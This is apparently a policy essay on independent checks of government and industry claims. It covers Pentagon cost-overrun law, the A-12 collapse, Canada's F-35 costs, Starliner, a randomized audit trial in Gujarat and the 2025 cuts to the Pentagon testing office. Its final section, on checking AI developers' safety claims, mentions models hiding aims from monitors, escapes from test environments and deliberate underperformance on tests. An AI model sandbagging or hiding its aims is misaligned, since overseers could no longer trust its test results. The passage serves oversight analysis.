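American law combines several of these routes for weapons that overrun their budgets. In 1982, after steep cost growth on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile, Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which at first only required the Pentagon to report large overruns. Representative David McCurdy, one of its sponsors, expected that senior officials, facing possible criticism, would ask whether a programme was still worth its higher cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy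 Act*. Senator John Tower objected that such reports would come too late to stop the overruns.

The rules apply to the cost per unit, which the Pentagon calculates both with and without development and construction costs. A programme has a "significant" breach if either figure rises by at least 15 per cent over its current baseline or 30 per cent over its original one. The breach is "critical" if the rise is at least 25 per cent over the current baseline or 50 per cent over the original. Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in the defence act for fiscal 2006 because the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline. That change alone put 11 more programmes in breach.

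Since 2009, a critical breach has carried a presumption of termination. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to find the root cause and, in consultation with CAPE's director, to estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing a reduced version or buying something else. The Secretary must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress that it is essential to national security, has no acceptable cheaper alternative, has higher priority than the programmes whose funding will be cut to pay for it and has managers who can control its costs. CAPE's director must also have found the new cost estimates reasonable. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* shows that Congress changed little of this in December 2025. The main change was the removal of a duty to consult a military council about requirements.

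CAPE's role in the certification gives it much less power than a veto. Its director judges whether the new cost estimate is realistic, so a programme whose costs have doubled can meet that condition if the estimate reflects the full increase.

The Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, went through this process in 2024. CAPE put the cost of a modified programme at $140.9 billion, up 81 per cent on the estimate of September 2020, according to DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review*. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, certified that the programme should continue, but he withdrew its approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it, which meant a delay of several years. The independent estimate changed the budget and the plan, but the government still wanted the missile.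 Only a critical breach lets the Pentagon raise a programme's original baseline, so Sentinel's managers can expect a higher one that is easier to meet.

The Pentagon rarely cancels a programme after a critical breach. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, and names three programmes from that period that the Pentagon cancelled afterwards: two helicopters and a military radio. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* counts four cancellations, but one of them was in 2001. POGO wants Congress to require its own explicit approval before a programme can continue after a critical breach.

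Lateness is part of the problem. The certification can come about eight months after a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach. More than half of all breaches occur during production, when the government has already paid for most of the development. A comparison with alternatives counts only future spending, so the more the government has already spent on a weapon, the better that weapon compares.

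The unit-cost measure can also mislead. Suppose development costs $10 billion and each of 100 aircraft costs $100 million to build, for an average of $200 million. If the government cuts the order to 60, the average rises to about $267 million. That is a critical breach, although total spending has fallen by $4 billion and nobody has mismanaged anything. *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (Losey, 2024) reports that the Air Force's Grey Wolf programme breached in 2024 after a cut in the number of helicopters on order. Real overruns can also occur without a breach. By 2016 the cost of each of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had risen by more than 20 per cent since the 2008 budget, but the Pentagon measured the class as a whole, which had not breached.

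### The A-12 aircraft

A finding can also arrive before the decision and still fail to change it. The A-12 was a stealth bomber that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the Navy's aircraft carriers. The fullest account of its collapse is Abba's *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026). Abba was an analyst in the Pentagon office that detected the overrun and plainly admired its head, Gary Christle. But much of the account comes from a 1990 Navy inquiry in which investigators questioned those involved under oath.

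Christle's office tracked large contracts already under way and was separate from the group that made independent cost estimates. It used a technique called earned value, which compares the budgeted cost of the work finished so far with its actual cost. Suppose a contract has a budget of $4 billion, and the contractor has spent $1.3 billion on work budgeted at $1 billion. If the remaining work overruns at the same rate, the contract will cost $5.2 billion.

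Until September 1989 the office belonged to the Pentagon's comptroller. This separated it from the officials who promoted weapons, but also from those who decided on them, who didn't always act on its warnings. The office then moved under the Under Secretary for Acquisition, a post created on the recommendation of a commission led by David Packard. The analysts feared for their independence, but Abba reports that the new acquisition leaders began asking for the analysts' figures, and that programme managers who couldn't explain those figures found the monthly meetings uncomfortable.

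The A-12 was so secret that the office could not see its data. In December 1989 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered a review of four major aircraft programmes, and the acquisition chief's deputy, Donald Yockey, got the analysts access on 26 March 1990. The first analyst to see the data promptly reported that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the data and told his superiors that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion, while the Navy and both contractors were still forecasting a cost below the ceiling. The contractors would have to pay for any overrun, but one too large for them to absorb would put the aircraft at risk.

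John Betti, the Under Secretary, heard the estimate on 4 April. The next day one of his staff mentioned it in a briefing to Cheney, but nobody discussed it in detail. On 13 April Betti telephoned the two companies' chief executives. General Dynamics said that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, but that the firms could absorb the excess. McDonnell Douglas said costs would stay below the ceiling. Betti then told Cheney that the A-12 had some cost risk and a tight schedule, but no specific problem. On 26 April Cheney announced that the programme would continue.

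About a month later the contractors admitted that the aircraft would be a year late, miss some of its specifications and cost more than they could absorb. Betti resigned in December, and the Navy terminated the contract in January 1991. The lawsuits lasted until 2014.

Betti later explained that he regarded Christle as "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. He had some reason for this view, since the analysts had had the data for less than two weeks. But they were new only because secrecy rules had kept them out, so secrecy first delayed the check and then gave officials a reason to discount it. Betti also asked the contractors to settle a dispute about their own forecast. The two partners on the contract gave him different answers, and that disagreement was itself a warning.

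The Navy's investigators found that both firms had excellent systems for tracking costs and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but no manager had relied on this information. One admiral had suppressed the bad figures to avoid distracting a senior official from approving the next stage. The investigators cleared Betti, although Christle and two others from Betti's own organisation had sat on the team. The Pentagon's Inspector General was harsher, concluding that Betti should have reconciled the two forecasts before Cheney reported favourably to Congress.

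I think the Inspector General identified what was missing, which was a requirement to resolve a billion-dollar disagreement before the decision. The move had gotten the office a hearing with the right people, but it had also left Betti to decide how strongly to put Christle's warning to Cheney.

### Canada's F-35 purchase

In July 2010 the Canadian government said it would buy 65 F-35 fighters without holding a competition, for C$9 billion plus maintenance. The following March the Parliamentary Budget Officer, Kevin Page, who analyses spending for Parliament, estimated that buying and running the aircraft for 30 years would cost US$29.3 billion. The US and Canadian dollars were then worth nearly the same. The defence department replied with a figure of C$14.7 billion over 20 years. The government kept its plan and won a majority in the election that May.

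In April 2012 Canada's Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, reported that National Defence had internally estimated the cost of the F-35 at about C$25 billion over 20 years before the government announced the purchase. The figure the department gave Parliament left out roughly C$10 billion, mostly operating costs such as fuel and salaries. Ministers objected that Canada would pay those costs whichever fighter it flew. That was a fair point about the choice of aircraft, but Parliament still needed to know the full cost.

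The government responded the same day by freezing the money for the purchase and putting a new secretariat outside the defence department in charge of the process. In December the accounting firm KPMG, in an outside review, put the cost at about C$45.8 billion over 42 years, and the government began looking at other aircraft.

The government gave way to Ferguson but not to Page, probably because Ferguson had better access. Both officers report to Parliament and both published their findings, so publication alone doesn't explain the difference. Page had to extrapolate from the rising cost per kilogram of earlier fighters, a method ministers could dismiss as crude. Ferguson had the department's files, and it was much harder for the department to dispute its own number. It also helped that the government had not signed a purchase contract.

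The findings changed the process of choosing a fighter more than the choice itself. After a competition, a later government agreed in January 2023 to buy 88 F-35s for an expected C$19 billion. By 2025 the Auditor General's office was reporting an expected purchase cost of C$27.7 billion. The delay also kept Canada's old fighters in service longer, so it is hard to say whether the country benefited overall.

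### Bringing Starliner home without its crew

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew docked after recovering four of the thrusters. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait months for a seat on SpaceX's Dragon.

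*'There was some tension in the room', NASA says* recounts that Boeing trusted a model it had built to predict how Starliner's thrusters would degrade during descent. NASA reviewed the flight data and test-fired a thruster on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico. The programme's manager, Steve Stich, said in Supercluster's *Astronauts Will Return Home on Dragon After Starliner Mission Fails* that a piece of Teflon had swelled and restricted the flow of propellant, and that this discovery changed opinions at NASA. It revealed a physical fault that the engineers could not yet model well.

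Stich said the teams had been "very split", according to Inverse. But at the final review on 24 August, every NASA organisation polled agreed that Starliner should return without its crew, SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* reported. One of them was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which the agency created after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 so that it could get technical assessments from outside its programmes.

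The analysis was independent of Boeing because NASA had its own test results and made the final choice, but it was much less independent of the programme office. A team that NASA appointed in 2025 to investigate the flight interviewed 66 people, and The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes at length from its report. Some interviewees thought that optimistic presentations from Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme amounted to lobbying. Some also felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The investigators found that NASA's hands-off approach in the programme's early years had left it short of data and knowledge about the spacecraft. NASA acknowledged in February 2026 that its wish for two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

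The same wish had already affected the launch. NASA had accepted the thruster risk although thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights. In August, by contrast, the fault was visible, two particular people's lives were at stake, and SpaceX could bring them home.

Starliner landed safely, but that is weak evidence that the decision was too cautious. Even if the chance of disaster were one in ten, nine flights in ten would land safely. During the descent another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, leaving only one backup for that direction of control. The investigators concluded that losing that backup would have killed anyone aboard.

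### Whether cost growth has fallen

Individual cases can't show whether independent offices improve decisions in general. The longest record tracks how much weapons' procurement costs grew after the Pentagon approved full development. McNicol and colleagues give figures for this growth, adjusted for inflation and the number of weapons bought, from before and after the Pentagon began making independent cost estimates.

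| Approved in fiscal years | Programmes | Average cost growth | Share growing by at least 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–73 | 15 | 30% | 40% |
| 1974–83 | 40 | 16% | 20% |
| 1984–92 | 57 | 16% | 19% |
| 1993–97 | 26 | 18% | 38% |

Average cost growth fell by nearly half when the cost group started work, and stayed down. That is encouraging, but the "before" group contains only 15 programmes. If the true share of large overruns had not changed, chance would still produce a gap as wide as that between 40 and 20 per cent about one time in six. The share had also returned almost to its old level by 1993–97, even though Congress had required independent estimates since 1983 and the cost group had gained staff in 1992. McNicol and colleagues point out that the process the Pentagon set up for reviewing the services' estimates might explain more of the improvement than the independent estimates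 do.

The defence budget is a further complication. *Are Changes in Acquisition Policy and Process and in Funding Climate Associated* (McNicol, 2015) examined 151 programmes approved between 1970 and 2007, grouping them by the Pentagon's buying rules at the time and by whether money was tight or plentiful. Its figures cover development as well as procurement, so they aren't comparable with those above.

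| Buying rules in force | Average growth, approved when money was tight | Average growth, approved when money was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–82 | 35% | 11% |
| 1983–89 | 34% | 13% |
| 2001–07 | 57% | 7% |

Once McNicol had allowed for the budget, the differences in cost growth between one set of rules and the next were small enough to be chance, but the difference between tight and plentiful years was too large for that. Of the programmes approved in tight years, 37 per cent later grew in cost by at least half, compared with 7 per cent of the others. McNicol's explanation is that when money is short, low estimates let the services fit more programmes into the budget, and the true costs emerge later.

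This affects how to read the earlier figures. The Pentagon approved the 1970–73 programmes when money was tight, while the next two groups both include years from the 1980s build-up. Money was tight again when the 1993–97 programmes were approved, and their share of large overruns was almost the same as the first group's. But the budget can't explain everything, because money was also tight for most of 1974–83 and average cost growth was still only 16 per cent.

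McNicol concluded that further changes to the buying process were unlikely to have a major effect on cost growth, but left open whether the regular programme reviews that Packard started in 1969 had helped. The costs of programmes from before 1970 had grown by an average of 48 per cent, though the data aren't fully comparable. The study also left out about 75 programmes that the Pentagon cancelled with little or no production, where an independent warning might have had its largest effect.

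Another reason the flat trend does not prove that independent estimates are useless is that officials rarely adopted them in full. They clearly did so for only one of the 25 programmes in McNicol and colleagues' accuracy study. The record therefore shows what happened when the Pentagon made independent estimates but mostly budgeted a different amount. Officials are probably most tempted to do that when money is tight, which is when the estimates would be most useful.

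The Pentagon averaged about 5.7 Nunn-McCurdy breaches a year over the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). More realistic estimates may have contributed to the fall. But the Pentagon was also starting fewer programmes and had cancelled some of the worst, and the rules don't cover some of its newer, faster programmes.

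Offices' accounts of their own success need more caution. When CAPE describes the money it has saved, it chooses the examples and guesses what the Pentagon would otherwise have spent. Abba's account has a similar weakness. Abba says cost control was much better in the years after the A-12, and cites an overrun of only 5.5 per cent on the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts in April 2000. That figure alone would make the problem look nearly solved, but McNicol found average cost growth of 66 per cent in programmes approved between 1994 and 2000. Both can be right, because Abba counted overruns on contracts still in progress, while McNicol tracked unit costs for years after approval.

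### When checking deters overstatement

An office may also do good that none of these figures capture, if firms make more honest claims because they expect a check. A firm that cares only about money gains by overstating its case when

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of the overstatement, p is the chance that somebody detects it and L is what the firm then loses.

Under American law, a contractor that knowingly uses false data to inflate a contract price by $10 million owes $20 million if auditors catch it. Ignoring interest and lost business, cheating pays unless the chance of detection is at least one in two. If the government sues for fraud under the False Claims Act, it can recover three times its loss, which lowers the threshold to one in three. A contractor owes no penalty for an innocent mistake, so it has little financial reason to look for errors in its own favour.

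Detecting an unrealistic cost forecast helps only if an official acts on the finding. Suppose an unrealistically low estimate is worth $300 million to a firm and an independent office has an 80 per cent chance of spotting it. If officials then cancel one programme in eight, which is about how often they did so after critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, the firm has a 10 per cent chance of losing the work. The potential loss would have to exceed $3 billion to deter it. Perfect detection would lower that threshold only to $2.4 billion, whereas acting on half of the findings would lower it to $750 million. The analysts who examined the A-12 already had good enough methods, but needed somebody to act on the result.

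A government can also reduce the benefit of proposing a low figure by budgeting at the independent estimate regardless of what the sponsor proposes, as Pentagon policy now generally requires. A low figure then does less to get a programme started, even if the office never proves that anyone meant to mislead.

The condition covers only deliberate overstatement. A team that believes its own forecast doesn't expect to be caught out, so better data or a second estimate will help more than a threat. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants cut their pollution when researchers made the plants' auditors more independent of them, which is evidence that firms respond to credible checks. Officials also overstate claims, but they face different losses. After the A-12 inquiry, the Navy forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another admiral and the programme manager. The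 Secretary of the Navy still kept the manager on the list for promotion to admiral.

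## Who appoints, pays and staffs the checkers

A credible check can lead to a firm losing its contract or an official missing a promotion, so both have reason to influence whoever carries it out. They might exert this influence through the person who appoints and dismisses the head of an office, or through its budget. They might also pick a friendly checker for a particular case, hold back the report, or offer the staff their next jobs. An office can be well protected against some of these methods but not others.

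### What makes an office independent

| | CAPE | DOT&E | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, with the Senate's consent | The President, with the Senate's consent, for 15 years |
| Who can dismiss the head | The President | The President, who must give Congress the reasons | Congress |
| Who sets the budget | The Secretary of Defense proposes it and Congress decides | The same, with a separate entry in the President's budget | Congress |
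| Who chooses the cases | Congress, by law, for major programmes | Congress for major programmes, the director for others | Mostly Congress |
| Who can hold back a report | The Pentagon | The Pentagon can keep the annual report from the public but not from Congress | GAO publishes its own, apart from restricted material |

GAO's head is the hardest of the three to remove, because the 15-year term is longer than any president can serve. The head also doesn't work for the department that GAO examines. But GAO depends on Congress for its money, and members of Congress often favour the programmes that GAO criticises.

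The U.S. Code protects DOT&E's director mainly from the officials who buy weapons. The President must choose the director "without regard to political affiliation", and the director and staff are independent of all Defense Department officials responsible for acquisition. The director must ask the military services to comment on the annual report, but can issue it without waiting for late comments.

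The director has less protection from the Secretary of Defense. Until 1993 the law said that the director reported to the Secretary personally, "without intervening review or approval". Congress deleted that sentence, and the following year it gave the director the present right to send views to the Secretary without anyone's permission. CAPE's director has the same right under the U.S. Code. This right stops a programme official from blocking a warning, but the Secretary can still ignore it.

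Congress once defined in law what made a cost estimate independent. The wording in force until 1996, given in the U.S. Code (2014), required the estimate to come from an office "not under the supervision, direction, or control" of the military department, agency or other part of the Pentagon directly responsible for developing or buying the weapon. Congress amended the definition that year but kept this test until the reform of 2009, as the notes in the U.S. Code (2011) show. An estimate now qualifies as independent if CAPE's director has conducted or approved it instead.

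The old definition of independence covered only the chain of command. An estimate could qualify even if the estimators' boss had already promised the weapon to Congress, or if the office had too few people to do more than adjust the service's figures. It could also qualify if every analyst hoped to work for the contractor and nobody outside the Pentagon could read the result.

The present wording is looser in one way, because "approved" lets a military service make the estimate and CAPE review it. But it puts one office in charge, and other parts of the law cover that office's access to records and its staffing, which the definition leaves out. CAPE's director is entitled to the services' estimates and records, including proprietary data. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to provide "sufficient professional staff", though it doesn't set a number.

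The choice of checker for a particular case can matter as much as who runs the office. In the dispute over the 1997 missile-defence test, the programme office arranged the outside review. Under the U.S. Code, a contractor that helped develop, build or test a weapon generally may not help set the criteria for evaluating it in operational tests.

The law does less to restrict where staff work after they leave. Programme managers and contracting officers on large contracts must wait a year before taking a salary from the contractor, but the rule doesn't list independent cost analysts or testers. An analyst who hopes to join a contractor has some reason to be lenient with it. A longer ban would reduce that temptation, but it would also discourage some of the people who understand the industry best from taking these jobs.

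### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The clearest evidence on what happens when firms choose their own checkers comes from India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to sample its air and water emissions. The scheme had safeguards on paper: audit teams had to requalify every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

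*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test, run with the state regulator, of a different arrangement. Before the test began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the existing audits were unreliable. Plants also reported paying about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the samples.

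The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned $1,050 an audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

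Near the end of the trial, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent were over it. The auditors had also reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one in that range, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean.

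Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

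Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

These results are consistent because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants also had the most to lose from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

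The estimated effect on emissions is less certain than the effect on false reports. Part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad.

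The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package, but the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

Contractors neither choose nor pay a government office such as CAPE, so it already has part of what the new rules provided. Pressure on CAPE is more likely to come from the Secretary or Congress. The trial didn't vary who appointed or funded the regulator, so its results are better evidence against letting firms hire their own auditors than for any particular way of running a public office.

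Back-checks would also be harder to adopt for some kinds of work. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, but nobody can compare a cost forecast with the final cost for years. An office could still have a second team redo a random fifth of its estimates without seeing the first results. That would reveal careless or slanted work, though not errors both teams made.

### Career analysts, secondees and research centres

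In fiscal 2023 CAPE had 157 staff and a budget of $67.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about $430,000 per person, so the budget must pay for much more than salaries. It equals about 0.04 per cent of the $170 billion that the Pentagon requested for procurement the following year. Not all of the staff estimate costs, because CAPE also helps prepare the defence budget and maintains the department's five-year spending plan.

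A 2018 RAND study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that CAPE lacked the people and data to do all the cost work the law required, or to do it rigorously.

An office can hire career analysts, who stay long enough to learn how past programmes went wrong and can carry that knowledge from one administration to the next. But they may grow attached to their own methods or fall behind the technology. In the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress responded to complaints about CAPE by ordering the Pentagon to set up a separate team to "critically assess" CAPE's methods, assumptions and data.

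Secondees, who come on loan from another organisation, bring more recent experience. A military officer who has flown a similar aircraft may notice a problem that a career analyst would miss. But the officer's service usually decides their next posting and promotion, so criticising one of its weapons could harm their career. The loan can also end abruptly. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E in 2025, he immediately sent civilians on the services' payrolls back to their services.

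Federally funded research centres can supply specialists whom an office could not easily recruit or keep busy all year. These centres are also less likely than a commercial contractor to have helped build the weapon being tested. DOT&E relied on one such centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), for technical analysis and for managing the Pentagon's raw test data.

The limits on such a centre's outside work protect it from contractors but leave it with few other customers, so it depends heavily on its sponsor. IDA has still published unwelcome findings, including McNicol and colleagues' finding that several of the Pentagon's independent cost estimates were very inaccurate. But the sponsor can end the work at any time, as Hegseth's order showed.

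In June 2025 IDA received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E. Its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that IDA could not keep its current workforce, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. IDA had considered this an "unlikely event". The termination also left DOT&E's own staff without access to test data for about two months. GAO has since asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

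### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* on 27 May 2025. The order said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and allowed only one member of the senior civil service. Everyone else was to receive a redundancy notice within seven days, and contractor support was to end in the same period. Hegseth also put Carroll Quade in temporary charge without a Senate vote. Quade was the deputy for test and evaluation at the Navy, one of the services that the office checks.

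According to the order, the changes would save more than $300 million a year, about 80 per cent of the office's annual cost, which CBS News put at roughly $377 million. Even at $250,000 a post, cutting 59 posts would save only about $15 million, so most of the rest had to come from contractors and test programmes.

Published counts of the staff before the cut vary widely. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gave 82 civilians, while CBS News gave 118. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) has the most detailed count, a table of authorised civilian posts. The table's starting total is lower, possibly because it leaves out units that the reorganisation abolished.

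| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the cyber unit had nearly regained its old size, but the land warfare unit had five posts, down from 19.

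The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. These totals are higher than the 251 and 152 that POGO reported, apparently because they include programmes that the office oversees only for live-fire testing. The office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

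The workload per post was still higher than before the cut, even though the list had been shortened. Before the cut, the four warfare units had 62 posts for 265 programmes, or about four programmes per post. In January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six per post. This is a rough measure because it counts administrative staff but leaves out military staff and contractors.

The officials who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. There were particular gaps in electronic warfare. Some also had trouble working on classified programmes because the office had lost secure workspace. They warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

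DOT&E also lost standing with the services. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly level with two-star generals, according to Military Times (2026). The reorganisation abolished their posts and gave their duties to less senior staff, who also kept their existing jobs. Generals can more easily dismiss objections from people several ranks below them.

In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more fast-track programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. The staff cuts may not be the main reason, because the law doesn't explicitly require the office to oversee them. DOT&E's staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid realistic testing. GAO has found that many fast-track programmes began with immature technology, so they may need outside testing more than most.

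Much of GAO's evidence about the effects of the cuts comes from DOT&E's staff, who have an interest in a larger office. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified a greater risk of hidden faults but didn't confirm a case in which one had reached troops. The lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, since an office with fewer people will find fewer faults.

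### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth defended a faster and riskier approach in a speech in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. On this view, the Pentagon should accept more failed or wasteful programmes if troops get useful weapons sooner. That can be worthwhile in an emergency, as with the Patriot missile in 1990. But weapons can also fail in combat, so cutting tests could increase the operational risk he wanted to reduce. GAO's earlier review found that serious disputes with DOT&E were uncommon, so shrinking the office is unlikely to save much time on most programmes.

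A better argument for the cuts is that the services already do most of the testing. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, a former senior defence official said a smaller DOT&E was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services had robust testing of their own. The official would be more concerned if the order lowered testing standards, which it didn't appear to do.

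This depends on the services reporting bad results candidly when fewer outsiders are looking. GAO's re-analysis of the Army's 1990 air-defence tests showed that they have not always done so. DOT&E duplicates some of the services' work, but a second opinion requires some overlap.

### Congress's response

Congress had already required DOT&E to have enough staff, but had left the number to the Pentagon. In December 2025 it also required the Secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office. It barred the Secretary from shrinking seven named activities, including cyber assessment, before October 2027, according to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Secretary can waive this ban after sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. The new law still set no minimum number of staff. A minimum would be crude, but Congress could easily tell whether the Pentagon had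 met it.

According to a summary of the U.S. Code, the amended law also lets DOT&E's director hire research centres, but only if the Secretary provides the money. The Secretary, who ended IDA's work, can therefore prevent the office from replacing it.

Congress has had trouble getting answers about the cuts. It gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter in which members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth what analysis supported the order and its promised savings. They also objected that the Pentagon had taken all the unclassified annual reports off DOT&E's website by 31 July.

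The members argued that Congress had always meant the public to see those reports, but the law requires only that Congress receive an unclassified version. To prevent the Pentagon from withholding the reports, Congress could require publication or publish its own copies.

### Closing an office by law or by budget

Congress can also abolish an office. In 2023 the House passed a defence bill that would have eliminated CAPE and removed the legal requirement for independent cost estimates. Some members had complained that CAPE was secretive and rarely discussed major budget issues with them. The Biden administration replied that median cost growth had fallen from 27 per cent to 3 per cent since 2009. That comparison probably overstates the improvement, because newer programmes have had less time to overrun. The Senate had backed CAPE, and the final act kept it.

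The same act barred CAPE from spending more than half of its operating funds for the year until Congress received an overdue report on missile defence. Withholding funds is a legitimate way for a legislature to get an answer, but lawmakers could easily use the same power to put pressure on an office whose estimates they disliked.

Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The office had advised members on scientific and technical questions since the 1970s, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. It had about 140 permanent staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and some members thought the office's reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work.

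Congress stopped funding the office, and the staff left. The law that created it was never repealed. GAO later began making technology assessments for Congress, but it had to build a new team to do them.

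## What AI developers claim about safety and how each claim can be checked

AI developers make their safety claims mainly in three kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests the developer ran on it. A risk report covers a developer's models and precautions together, and the developer updates it periodically. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

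Some of these documents are quite candid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the 186-page report that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August 2026. The report contained a lot of new information that the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. But this approval depended on assuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A government that relies on such a report without an independent check has to make the same assumption.

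The claims fall into six groups, and a checker needs different access to test each one.

| Claim | What the developer offers | What a checker would do | Access needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Test scores | Try hard to draw the ability out | The model without its refusals, plus tools and computing time | Whether a better method would draw out more |
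| Safeguards hold | Results of staged attacks | Attack the finished product and measure the effort each success takes | The product and details of its filters and account controls | Attacks nobody has invented yet |
| The model's own conduct is acceptable | Staged tests and monitoring records | Search real records, test the monitors and examine the model's internal workings | Logs, training details and the model itself | Aims the model hides |
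| Weights and test environments are secure | Security audits and incident reports | Attempt a break-in and an escape | Networks, access logs and premises | Thefts and escapes nobody noticed |
| AI is not speeding up research past a threshold | Trends in test scores and staff surveys | Recalculate the trend and interview researchers | Scores of unreleased models, computing records and staff | How fast research would have gone without AI |
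| The developer followed its procedures | Its own statement | Compare dated records with the promise | Internal documents and staff | Decisions nobody wrote down |

### Dangerous abilities

A checker can refute the claim that a model lacks an ability by getting the model to demonstrate it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) accepts that behavioural tests, which examine only what a model does, are enough to show that an ability is present. Showing that an ability is absent is harder, because a model that has it can still fail a test. The tester may have phrased the task badly or withheld tools that a real user would have. The model may also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

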